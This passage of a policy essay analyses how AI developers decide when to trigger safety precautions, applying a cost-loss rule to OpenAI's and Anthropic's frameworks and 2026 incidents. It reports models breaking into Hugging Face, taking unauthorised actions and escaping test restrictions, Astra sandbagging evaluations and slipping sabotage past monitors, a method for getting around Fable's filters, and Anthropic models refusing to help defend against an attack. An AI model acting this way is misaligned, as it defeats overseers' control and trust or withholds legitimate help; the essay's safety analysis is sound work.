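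Outside evaluators often have little time to run those tests. Some now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked.

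Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing during training. METR also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to forecast them before training begins. Earlier tests would leave more time to prepare safeguards, but developers would still have to test the finished model, which may be more capable.

### Deciding in advance when a precaution ends

A developer that acts on weak evidence will often have to reverse its decision, so it needs to know beforehand what would justify a reversal. The 5 percent threshold applies only to the decision to start the hold. Once the hold is under way, the developer cannot recover what it has spent, so it should compare the remaining cost with the expected loss from releasing the model now.

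| Weeks completed | Remaining cost of the hold | Release early if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 billion | 5% |
| 2 | $0.33 billion | 3.3% |
| 4 | $0.17 billion | 1.7% |
| 5 | $0.08 billion | 0.8% |

A clean result on the better test leaves a probability of 2.4 percent, which is low enough to end the hold after two weeks but not after four. If that test took more than about three weeks, it would be worthless, because the developer would do better to finish the safeguards even after a clean result. These thresholds assume that the safeguards give no protection until they are complete. If half-finished safeguards prevented part of the loss, ending the hold early would be easier to justify.

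For a precaution with no natural end, such as monitoring or restricted access, the developer should instead hold regular reviews and compare the cost of keeping it until the next review with the loss that keeping it would prevent. The developer can lift the precaution when new evidence lowers p, when L falls because defenders have fixed the weaknesses an attacker would exploit, or when e falls because attackers can get the same help from another model.

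The developer should also fix the number of tests in advance and count all the results. If it repeats the imagined test until one result is clean, a dangerous model has a 67 percent chance of passing within five independent attempts, and a harmless model is almost certain to pass. A clean result obtained this way lowers the probability of danger only from 31 to 23 percent, which is far too little to justify release. A report that mentioned only the last test would make the result look much more convincing.

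A precaution can end in stages. After one of its models got around the restrictions of its test environment, OpenAI paused internal access, then restored limited access after running new evaluations and adding monitoring. Abaluck's proposal for regulating AI through forecasts includes a rule for starting a pause and a rule for ending it. A written rule for ending a precaution should specify the evidence required, the version of the model it must come from, and who decides whether it is sufficient.

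A plan to wait for more evidence should also specify what happens if that evidence never arrives. If a technical fault kept the developer's second test from producing a result, the probability of danger would still be 31 percent when the deadline passed, and releasing the model on the planned date without the safeguards would carry an expected loss of $3.08 billion. A deadline should therefore trigger a new decision, and the precaution should stay in place until someone makes that decision.

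## How written policies set the trigger

Developers' safety policies rarely mention a probability. A typical policy requires a precaution once a model "reaches" a capability threshold, or once the company "cannot rule out" that it has. Each phrase still determines how probable the danger has to be before the company acts. The cost-loss rule can convert the phrase into a rough probability, which we can use to see what kind of precaution the phrase suits.

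### Three standards of proof

A company that waits until evaluators have demonstrated a capability requires a very high probability before it acts. If "demonstrated" means at least 90 percent, the standard suits a cost-loss ratio of 0.9, where a miss is only a ninth as bad as a false alarm. With the worked example's expected loss of $10 billion, that standard makes sense for a precaution that costs about $9 billion, such as scrapping a major model, but not for a six-week hold that costs $0.5 billion.

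A policy that requires precautions when a company "cannot rule out" a danger reverses the burden of proof. If the company considers a danger ruled out only when its probability is below 1 percent, the standard suits a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In the worked example, a $0.1 billion precaution, such as extra filters, has this ratio.

A fixed score is harder to translate into a probability of danger, because that probability depends on the base rate. The best trigger in the worked example was a score with a likelihood ratio of 0.47. A model with that score has a 0.5 percent probability of being dangerous if the base rate is 1 percent, 5 percent if it is 10 percent, and 32 percent if it is 50 percent. The base rate rises as models improve, so a policy with a fixed score triggers precautions at an increasingly high probability of danger.

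The table applies the standards to the hold in the worked example, using the imagined test and a base rate of 10 percent. The probabilities assigned to the standards' phrases are illustrative.

| Standard | Probability at which the developer acts | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Expected expense per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability demonstrated | 90% | 4% | 0.03% | $0.96 billion |
| Best trigger score | 5% | 90% | 35% | $0.30 billion |
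| Cannot rule out (1% or more) | 1% | 99% | 72% | $0.39 billion |
| Cannot rule out (0.1% or more) | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 97% | $0.49 billion |

Waiting for a demonstration costs almost as much as releasing every model untested, and the strictest version of "cannot rule out" is almost the same as holding every model. A more expensive hold would change the ranking. If the hold cost $5 billion, acting at 1 percent would cost about $3.7 billion per model, compared with $1.0 billion for waiting until 90 percent.

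The standards also give developers different incentives to test well. Weak tests seldom demonstrate a dangerous capability, so a developer that acts only on demonstrations can avoid precautions by testing badly. If the developer must instead act whenever it cannot rule out the capability, weak tests make precautions more likely. One all-clear from the imagined test leaves a 2.7 percent probability of danger, too high for a company that requires less than 1 percent. A second, independent all-clear would lower it to 0.7 percent. But a company that finds this burdensome can relax what it means by "rule out", and outsiders will not notice if it never gave a numerical threshold.

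### What OpenAI's wording commits it to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

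OpenAI requires stronger evidence for each successive step. The company tests any model with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, starts work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross it, and requires the safeguards once it determines that the model has crossed it. Testing on the weakest evidence makes sense because testing costs the least. But "likely" usually means more than 50 percent, which is too high for starting work on safeguards unless that work costs more than half the loss it would prevent.

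For automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI decides whether the model has reached it using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not the scores alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, explains that some tests can help rule a capability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. Because these tests are used for screening, their hit rate matters more than their false alarm rate.

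The Preparedness Framework calls for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the hit rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are true. The two goals conflict when the cost-loss ratio is low. At the best trigger in the worked example, only 22 percent of alarms are true. If the developer raised the trigger until 80 percent were true, the test would catch only 19 percent of dangerous models. OpenAI doesn't specify a figure for either, so its evaluators have to choose the balance between them.

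The Frontier Governance Framework describes OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". OpenAI presents this as something it has done, not as a promise to do it every time, and the rule for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold does not contain the words "cannot rule out". OpenAI used the same standard for Astra in August 2026.

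OpenAI wrote a more precise version of the standard into its internal monitoring that month. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The deadline prevents the activity from continuing indefinitely while the alarm is unresolved. A demanding standard is reasonable here because pausing one activity causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

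The definition of harm also affects the trigger. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a disaster did $200 billion in harm and the other figures in the worked example stayed the same, the hold would be worthwhile above a probability of 25 percent. The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. A 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $10 million, so harm at that level alone could never justify a $0.5 billion hold, though it could justify a cheap filter.

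OpenAI also doesn't specify how much of the risk a safeguard has to remove, which corresponds to e, the share of the loss removed, in the cost-loss rule. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

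For Critical models, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing the standard itself. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. However, it designated Astra as Critical under the existing version on 1 September 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

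OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were reaching thresholds the company had mostly imagined in 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. Training would stop by default unless someone could justify continuing. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this practice, and it appears to have published no replacement for the 2025 version of its rules by early December.

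### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

Anthropic originally linked its capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were fixed sets of safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with the ASL-2 safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Before releasing a model that had passed a threshold, the company had to put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need even stronger ones. A model just below a threshold did not qualify for the ASL-2 safeguards, so this was another form of "cannot rule out". The policy did not specify its tolerance for error beyond the word "sufficiently".

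Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure that the model needed them. The company later acknowledged that evaluations may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that a developer may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity".

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it described as a voluntary framework revised after more than two years' experience of its benefits and shortcomings. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July. It moves the ASLs to an appendix and gives most prominence to recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports, with rules for external review.

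In a risk report, Anthropic could estimate the probability of danger and explain why it accepts the remaining risk, which is close to what the cost-loss rule requires. A fixed level can't express that uncertainty. But outsiders would find it harder to hold the company accountable using a report written after the tests than using a level set beforehand, unless the company has also committed to act at a particular level of risk.

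The duty to write a report can have a trigger too. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Because each later model is compared with Opus 4.5, a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a report, which might never happen if each model were compared only with the one before it.

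### Limits, buffers and margins

A number makes a trigger easier to check, but people still need to know what it measures. xAI's August 2025 risk framework allowed release only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and similar subjects. This limits how often the safeguards can fail. A model with a dangerous capability could pass by refusing to use it, so the figure bears on e, not p. The figure is also not a cost-loss ratio, although the worked example has a ratio of 1 in 20.

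Repeated attempts weaken this limit, as they do any refusal rate. Ten independent attempts, each with a 1 in 20 chance of success, would have a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The size of the test also matters. A model whose true rate of answering restricted queries is 10 percent, twice the limit, would pass a 20-query test 12 percent of the time but a 100-query test only about 2 percent of the time.

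Some developers base a trigger on the computing power used to train a model. This is easy to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it can miss small dangerous models and make evaluators test many large harmless ones. The organisation recommends it only as a first filter. Many false alarms are acceptable at that stage because they lead only to further testing, which takes few resources.

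Google DeepMind deliberately sets its alert threshold below the danger line, so a model can trigger an alert before it is dangerous. In the earlier example with a threshold of 40-hour tasks, quarterly tests and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the alert would have to come at about 26 hours to cover the three months between tests. To also leave time for running the test and preparing the safeguards, it would have to come at 19 hours. Outsiders don't know the size of Google DeepMind's safety buffer, so they cannot check which of these delays it covers.

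The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety chapter to add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguard failures, but the Code does not set a size for it. OpenAI cites its "cannot rule out" practice as an example of such a margin.

The cost-loss rule can already account for each of these uncertainties. For example, correcting the imagined test for weak elicitation raised the probability of danger after an all-clear from 2.7 to 6.9 percent. That is above the 5 percent threshold, so the developer would hold the model instead of releasing it. This correction is the safety margin, and a developer that also halved the threshold because of weak elicitation would count the same weakness twice.

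### Binding triggers or judgement at the time

The main argument for fixing a trigger in advance is that decision-makers will be under pressure when an alarm arrives. Executives will know what a delay would cost that quarter, while the disaster is uncertain and most of its victims would be strangers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that safeguards against the most severe risks can take a long time to prepare, so everyone involved needs to know beforehand what will trigger them. It warns that decisions may become ad hoc without preset thresholds.

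A fixed trigger also lets outsiders check whether a company kept its word. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. But the wording often lets companies skip such steps without breaking their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing. The median score was 18 percent, and no company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and it covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

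There is also a strong case for judgement, because tests go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. An automatic rule would have accepted the original score. Fixed trigger scores also become outdated. If the base rate in the worked example rose from 10 to 50 percent, the developer's expected cost per model would be $0.81 billion with the old trigger, $0.48 billion with an updated one, and $0.50 billion if it held every model.

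The expected cost of discretion can be calculated in the same way. If executives ignored one alarm in ten, regardless of how strong the evidence was, the expected cost under the best trigger would rise from $0.30 billion to $0.37 billion. Automatically obeying a trigger at the midpoint would cost less, at $0.33 billion. Occasionally ignoring alarms is therefore worse than having a somewhat misplaced trigger, but better than having a badly outdated one. A sensible compromise is to make the response to an alarm automatic and use judgement in scheduled reviews of the trigger, held before the next model's results arrive.

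Room for exceptions matters most when the person who can grant them also bears the burden of the precaution. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and may do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This agrees with the cost-loss rule, since a precaution prevents less harm when attackers can use another model. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that if every company measures itself against the others, they could all lower their standards together.

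Companies can also rewrite a voluntary rule shortly before it applies. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement to exclude theft by any sophisticated insider. It called this a minor revision and recorded it in a public changelog, which at least let critics see it.

Laws can make such promises more binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The hold in the worked example costs 500 times as much as one fine, so the fine alone would not persuade a reluctant developer to follow its policy, and might even encourage it to write a vaguer one.

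### Warning levels before the red line

Biological risk is especially hard to evaluate because nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone build and release a real weapon. Evaluators have to rely on partial evidence, such as knowledge tests and laboratory exercises. Even honest evaluators will lean towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, because they need only point to one step that remains uncertain, whereas concluding that it has requires evidence about nearly the whole process.

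Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met its threshold for helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons. It took protective measures for both. No trigger required the measures for novel weapons, though they may well have been wise.

One proposal is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something evaluators can measure, such as how much faster novices complete a laboratory task with the model or how often an expert has to correct its advice. Developers would commit in advance to a response at each level, and anyone who opposed that response would have to explain why.

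A simple calculation shows what such levels could add. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release. The calculation assumes, for illustration, that a model is dangerous only if it can help with all five, and that there is an independent 50 percent chance it can help with each stage evaluators have not settled. The last column uses the earlier example, in which filters are the best choice when the chance that the model is dangerous is between 2 and 8 percent, and a hold is best above 8 percent.

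| Stages at which the model clearly helps | Probability that it helps with all five | Best precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Filters |
| 1 | 6% | Filters |
| 2 | 13% | Hold |
| 3 | 25% | Hold |
| 4 | 50% | Hold |

A developer that waited for proof of all five stages would take no precautions in any of these cases. Assuming that the stages are independent probably understates the danger, because a model that helps with one difficult stage is more likely to help with the next.

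OpenAI did the opposite in 2025, when it dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework, saying they had played no part in its work. That is a fair reason under the cost-loss rule, because a level is useful only if it leads to a different action. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the new version, objects to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the tracked risks, because developers need to track risks long before they become problems. Warning levels would meet both concerns if each one required a specific precaution. Defining the levels is harder, and no one seems to have done it in enough detail for a developer to adopt them.

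### A tripwire based on forecasts

Abaluck proposes replacing the capability threshold with a forecast of harm. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would use several AI models as forecasters, with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer continued as planned. If the combined forecast exceeded a preset level, regulators would pause further frontier development and conduct a human audit.

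Abaluck prefers forecasts because a demonstrated capability may be a poor guide to danger or may come too late. But he does not settle on a risk threshold. He considers immediate action necessary if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10 percent, but acknowledges that a much lower risk could justify a shutdown.

Under the cost-loss rule, the tripwire should be C/(eH), where H is the harm from the disaster itself, because a forecast of disaster already includes p. Suppose an industry-wide pause costs $50 billion and would prevent a disaster that does $10 trillion in harm. The pause is worthwhile if the forecast is above 0.5 percent, or above 1 percent if the pause would remove only half the risk. The 10 percent figure is therefore far too high for a general threshold, assuming anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough to use one.

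The trigger also depends on how forecasts are combined. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. If five independent disasters each had a probability of 0.4 percent, the headline figure would be 0.4 percent, which is below a 1 percent tripwire, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2 percent.

His rule for resuming is more precise than most. Regulators would lift the pause when the forecast probability of disaster, assuming that development resumed, had stayed lower for a fixed period. Without that assumption, the forecast would fall simply because development had stopped. The fixed period keeps one favourable estimate from ending the pause. However, the pause could last indefinitely if the forecast never fell, so regulators would still need to review regularly whether the pause was doing more good than harm.

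Abaluck does not think AI forecasters are ready to work alone. By his estimate, the best models now match the median forecaster from the general public but remain behind superforecasters. He would first test them on more frequent events, such as benchmark results and minor security incidents, and add superforecasters' predictions until the models caught up. Developers might hide information from the AI forecasters, and the forecasters might collude, so the proposal includes audits, penalties for concealment, and forecasters from several sources.

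### What a usable trigger states

A trigger is usable if an outsider could later determine whether it fired and whether the developer obeyed it. The hold in the worked example needs five entries to meet this standard.

| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The model scores at least 0.40 on a named version of the test, with a stated level of elicitation |
| Action | No release for six weeks while the developer strengthens the safeguards |
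| Implied probability | 5 percent, assuming a base rate of 10 percent, with a new trigger score if the base rate changes |
| Who decides | The head of evaluations declares the alarm, and only the board can waive the hold, in writing |
| What ends it | The safeguards pass their tests, or new evidence after two weeks puts the probability below 3.3 percent |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for internal monitoring is nearly complete. It specifies the event, the action, the people responsible and a deadline, but not the evidence needed to resume a paused activity. OpenAI's requirement for Critical models specifies a drastic action and a decision-maker, but it leaves the probability to judgement and largely lets the company decide when the halt ends.

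Developers omit the implied probability more often than any other entry. A developer that does not trust its estimate could publish a range, such as 2 to 10 percent. Even a range would let a regulator see that the company does not intend to wait for proof, and would give the board a figure to compare with the cost of the hold.

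## What happened when triggers fired

Developers rarely publish the probability of danger that led them to take a precaution, so outsiders must infer it from their decisions. A single decision gives only an upper or lower limit. For example, a developer that takes a precaution when it puts the probability at 20 percent is acting as if the cost-loss ratio, adjusted for the share of the loss the precaution removes, were below 20 percent, while one that declines is acting as if the ratio were higher.

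The inference also requires knowing what prompted the decision, which was often something other than an evaluation of the model's abilities.

| When | Precaution | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards | Capability evaluations that did not settle the question |
| June 2026 | The US government restricts access to two Anthropic models | A report of a way around one model's safeguards |
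| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Two security incidents |
| August 2026 | OpenAI holds back Astra | Capability evaluations |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Shortcomings in its misuse filters |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | A decision to raise its own safety standard |

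Only the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and the restrictions on Astra began with a dangerous capability evaluation.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required ASL-3 safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* acknowledges that the company did not yet know whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards.

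The tests had narrowed down how much protection Claude Opus 4 needed but had not settled it. Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that models in the near future might need more protection. It ruled out needing anything stronger than ASL-3 for Opus 4. A critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, cites a TIME article for the more worrying result that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build bioweapons.

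To prevent misuse, Anthropic used separate programs to check questions and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information about weapons. It also offered outsiders bounties for finding ways around these programs. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out a model's weights, which are very large.

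*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Anthropic started work on the safeguards before it had a model that needed them. By the time Opus 4 was ready, the company had already spent much of the money, and applying the safeguards added only moderate computing costs. A developer that prepares early can therefore take precautions on weaker evidence of danger.

If the safeguards resembled the filters in the worked example, they would be worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent that the model had crossed the line. Anthropic published no probability, but a company that couldn't tell whether its model had crossed the line would probably have put it higher than that. We can't infer a lower limit for Anthropic's ratio from its decision to release Sonnet 3.7 without the safeguards, because the safeguards were still in preparation and waiting for them would have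 cost much more than using them.

Some later evidence suggests the danger was smaller than the tests implied. In the earlier calculation, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lowered a 10 percent probability of danger to 4.4 or 1.8 percent, depending on how much help counts as dangerous. Those figures fall on either side of the 2 percent threshold, so someone who had known the trial's result in advance could still reasonably have switched the safeguards on.

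Critics doubted that the safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic met an ASL-3 security requirement that it had narrowed, and so made easier, about a week earlier. The measures against misuse were designed to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous help, rather than every trick that extracts a single fact. That may be sensible if an attacker needs help with many steps, but it lowers e, the share of the loss that the precaution removes.

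Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The precaution was therefore reversible, at least in principle.

### Astra and the break-in that came before it

OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer of 2026, for different reasons. The two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the pause, Axios reported. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI paused some of its training.

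In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes a similar pause at Anthropic after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Both companies were responding to something a model had already done, so they did not need to estimate whether it was capable of doing it.

The response to Astra's test results began on the night of 6 August. Internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and hacking, and together with expert assessments they led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. The company had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. It announced the finding the next day, along with several steps:

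- stricter isolation of test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection for the model's weights
- a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements
- monitoring of Astra whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt risky activity
- tests by government agencies and selected AI safety organisations

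Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

OpenAI did not give a probability for a Critical level, so nobody outside can tell how cautious the company was. Its decision implies a very low cost-loss ratio if it thought that level was barely possible, but is compatible with a much higher ratio if it thought the level was likely.

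The further tests greatly strengthened the case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of hacking tasks. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran two of the sets.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (up to four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
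| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (Irregular) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the defences in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

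The evidence was mixed. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's perfect score on a public benchmark was also suspect, because the model failed to exploit the software flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that.

A model meets one of the two alternative definitions of Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI described success against two such systems, so its conclusion depended on a judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be. Irregular's failures suggest that the model was closer to the threshold than the word "Critical" implies, but they do not refute the conclusion, because another team with more time might have succeeded.

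OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold and released it two days later, four weeks after the first alarm. At launch, only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, had access to its full hacking abilities. The evaluation caused only part of the delay. A spokesperson told Forlini that everything had stopped after Hugging Face and that the company had then taken extra time to make the launch safe.

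The rule allows a developer to release a model it has just confirmed is dangerous if the safeguards are good enough. By September p was close to 1 by OpenAI's own account, so the decision depended on e. In the worked example, releasing the model without safeguards causes an expected loss of about $333 million a week if the harm is spread over 30 weeks, while each week of delay costs about $83 million. If the capability is certainly present, another week's delay is worthwhile only if the safeguards leave more than a quarter of the loss. On those illustrative figures, OpenAI acted as if its safeguards removed at least three-quarters of the loss. Any improvement it could have made to them in the extra week would strengthen the case for waiting.

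The published evidence on the safeguards is mixed. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliability.

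People criticised this kind of response both for doing too little and for being too cautious. Before the Astra finding, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had argued that survival required companies to coordinate a slowdown, which no single company's delay can achieve. Others had reason to fear excessive caution. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face fight off the July attack, and Hugging Face said it had to turn to an open-source Chinese model instead.

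### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

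Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. The report did not reveal a new capability, since Anthropic already treated Fable's hacking ability as dangerous and had added the safeguards for that reason. In the cost-loss rule, the new evidence concerned e, not p.

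The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, and criticizes the government's letter for giving no details of its concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the opposing view of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who maintained that the trick could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right, the order was a late response to a company that should have acted first.

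Anthropic's later tests supported its account. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The trick therefore gave attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong.

Part of the confusion came from how Anthropic had set its filters. It chose to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the Amazon method got past the filters only within that margin. As an unexpected result of the low trigger, outsiders could mistake a way to get these probably harmless requests answered for access to the dangerous abilities the filters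 were meant to block.

Whether the withdrawal was worthwhile depended on the alternatives as well as on the probability that the trick gave attackers dangerous new help. At the worked example's rates, a 19-day withdrawal costs about $0.23 billion. If the withdrawal were the only way to get the weakness fixed, it could prevent the whole $10 billion loss and would be worthwhile at any probability above 2.3 percent. If Anthropic could have fixed the weakness with the model still on sale, the withdrawal would have prevented only 19 days of harm, or about $0.9 billion, and the threshold would be 25 percent. The dispute about whether Anthropic had refused to act therefore matters as much as the dispute about the trick.

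The calculation means little if the government had other motives. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on other companies' comparable models, and that the defence secretary, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the order. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the procedure, arguing that the order imposed the kind of mandatory approval that a recent executive order had expressly ruled out.

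The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let selected US organisations use Mythos again, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

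Anthropic has since proposed that companies score such tricks on four criteria: how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to find. The first would have been the most useful in June. Anthropic had already compared the trick with existing tools by the day of the order, so even a day of joint testing might have narrowed the disagreement before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

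### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

An evaluation of the new model could not have triggered the delay, because its training had not begun. Anthropic delayed training as a precaution, based on what it expected the model to become. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a good reason to act sooner, but Amodei did not present it as the trigger.

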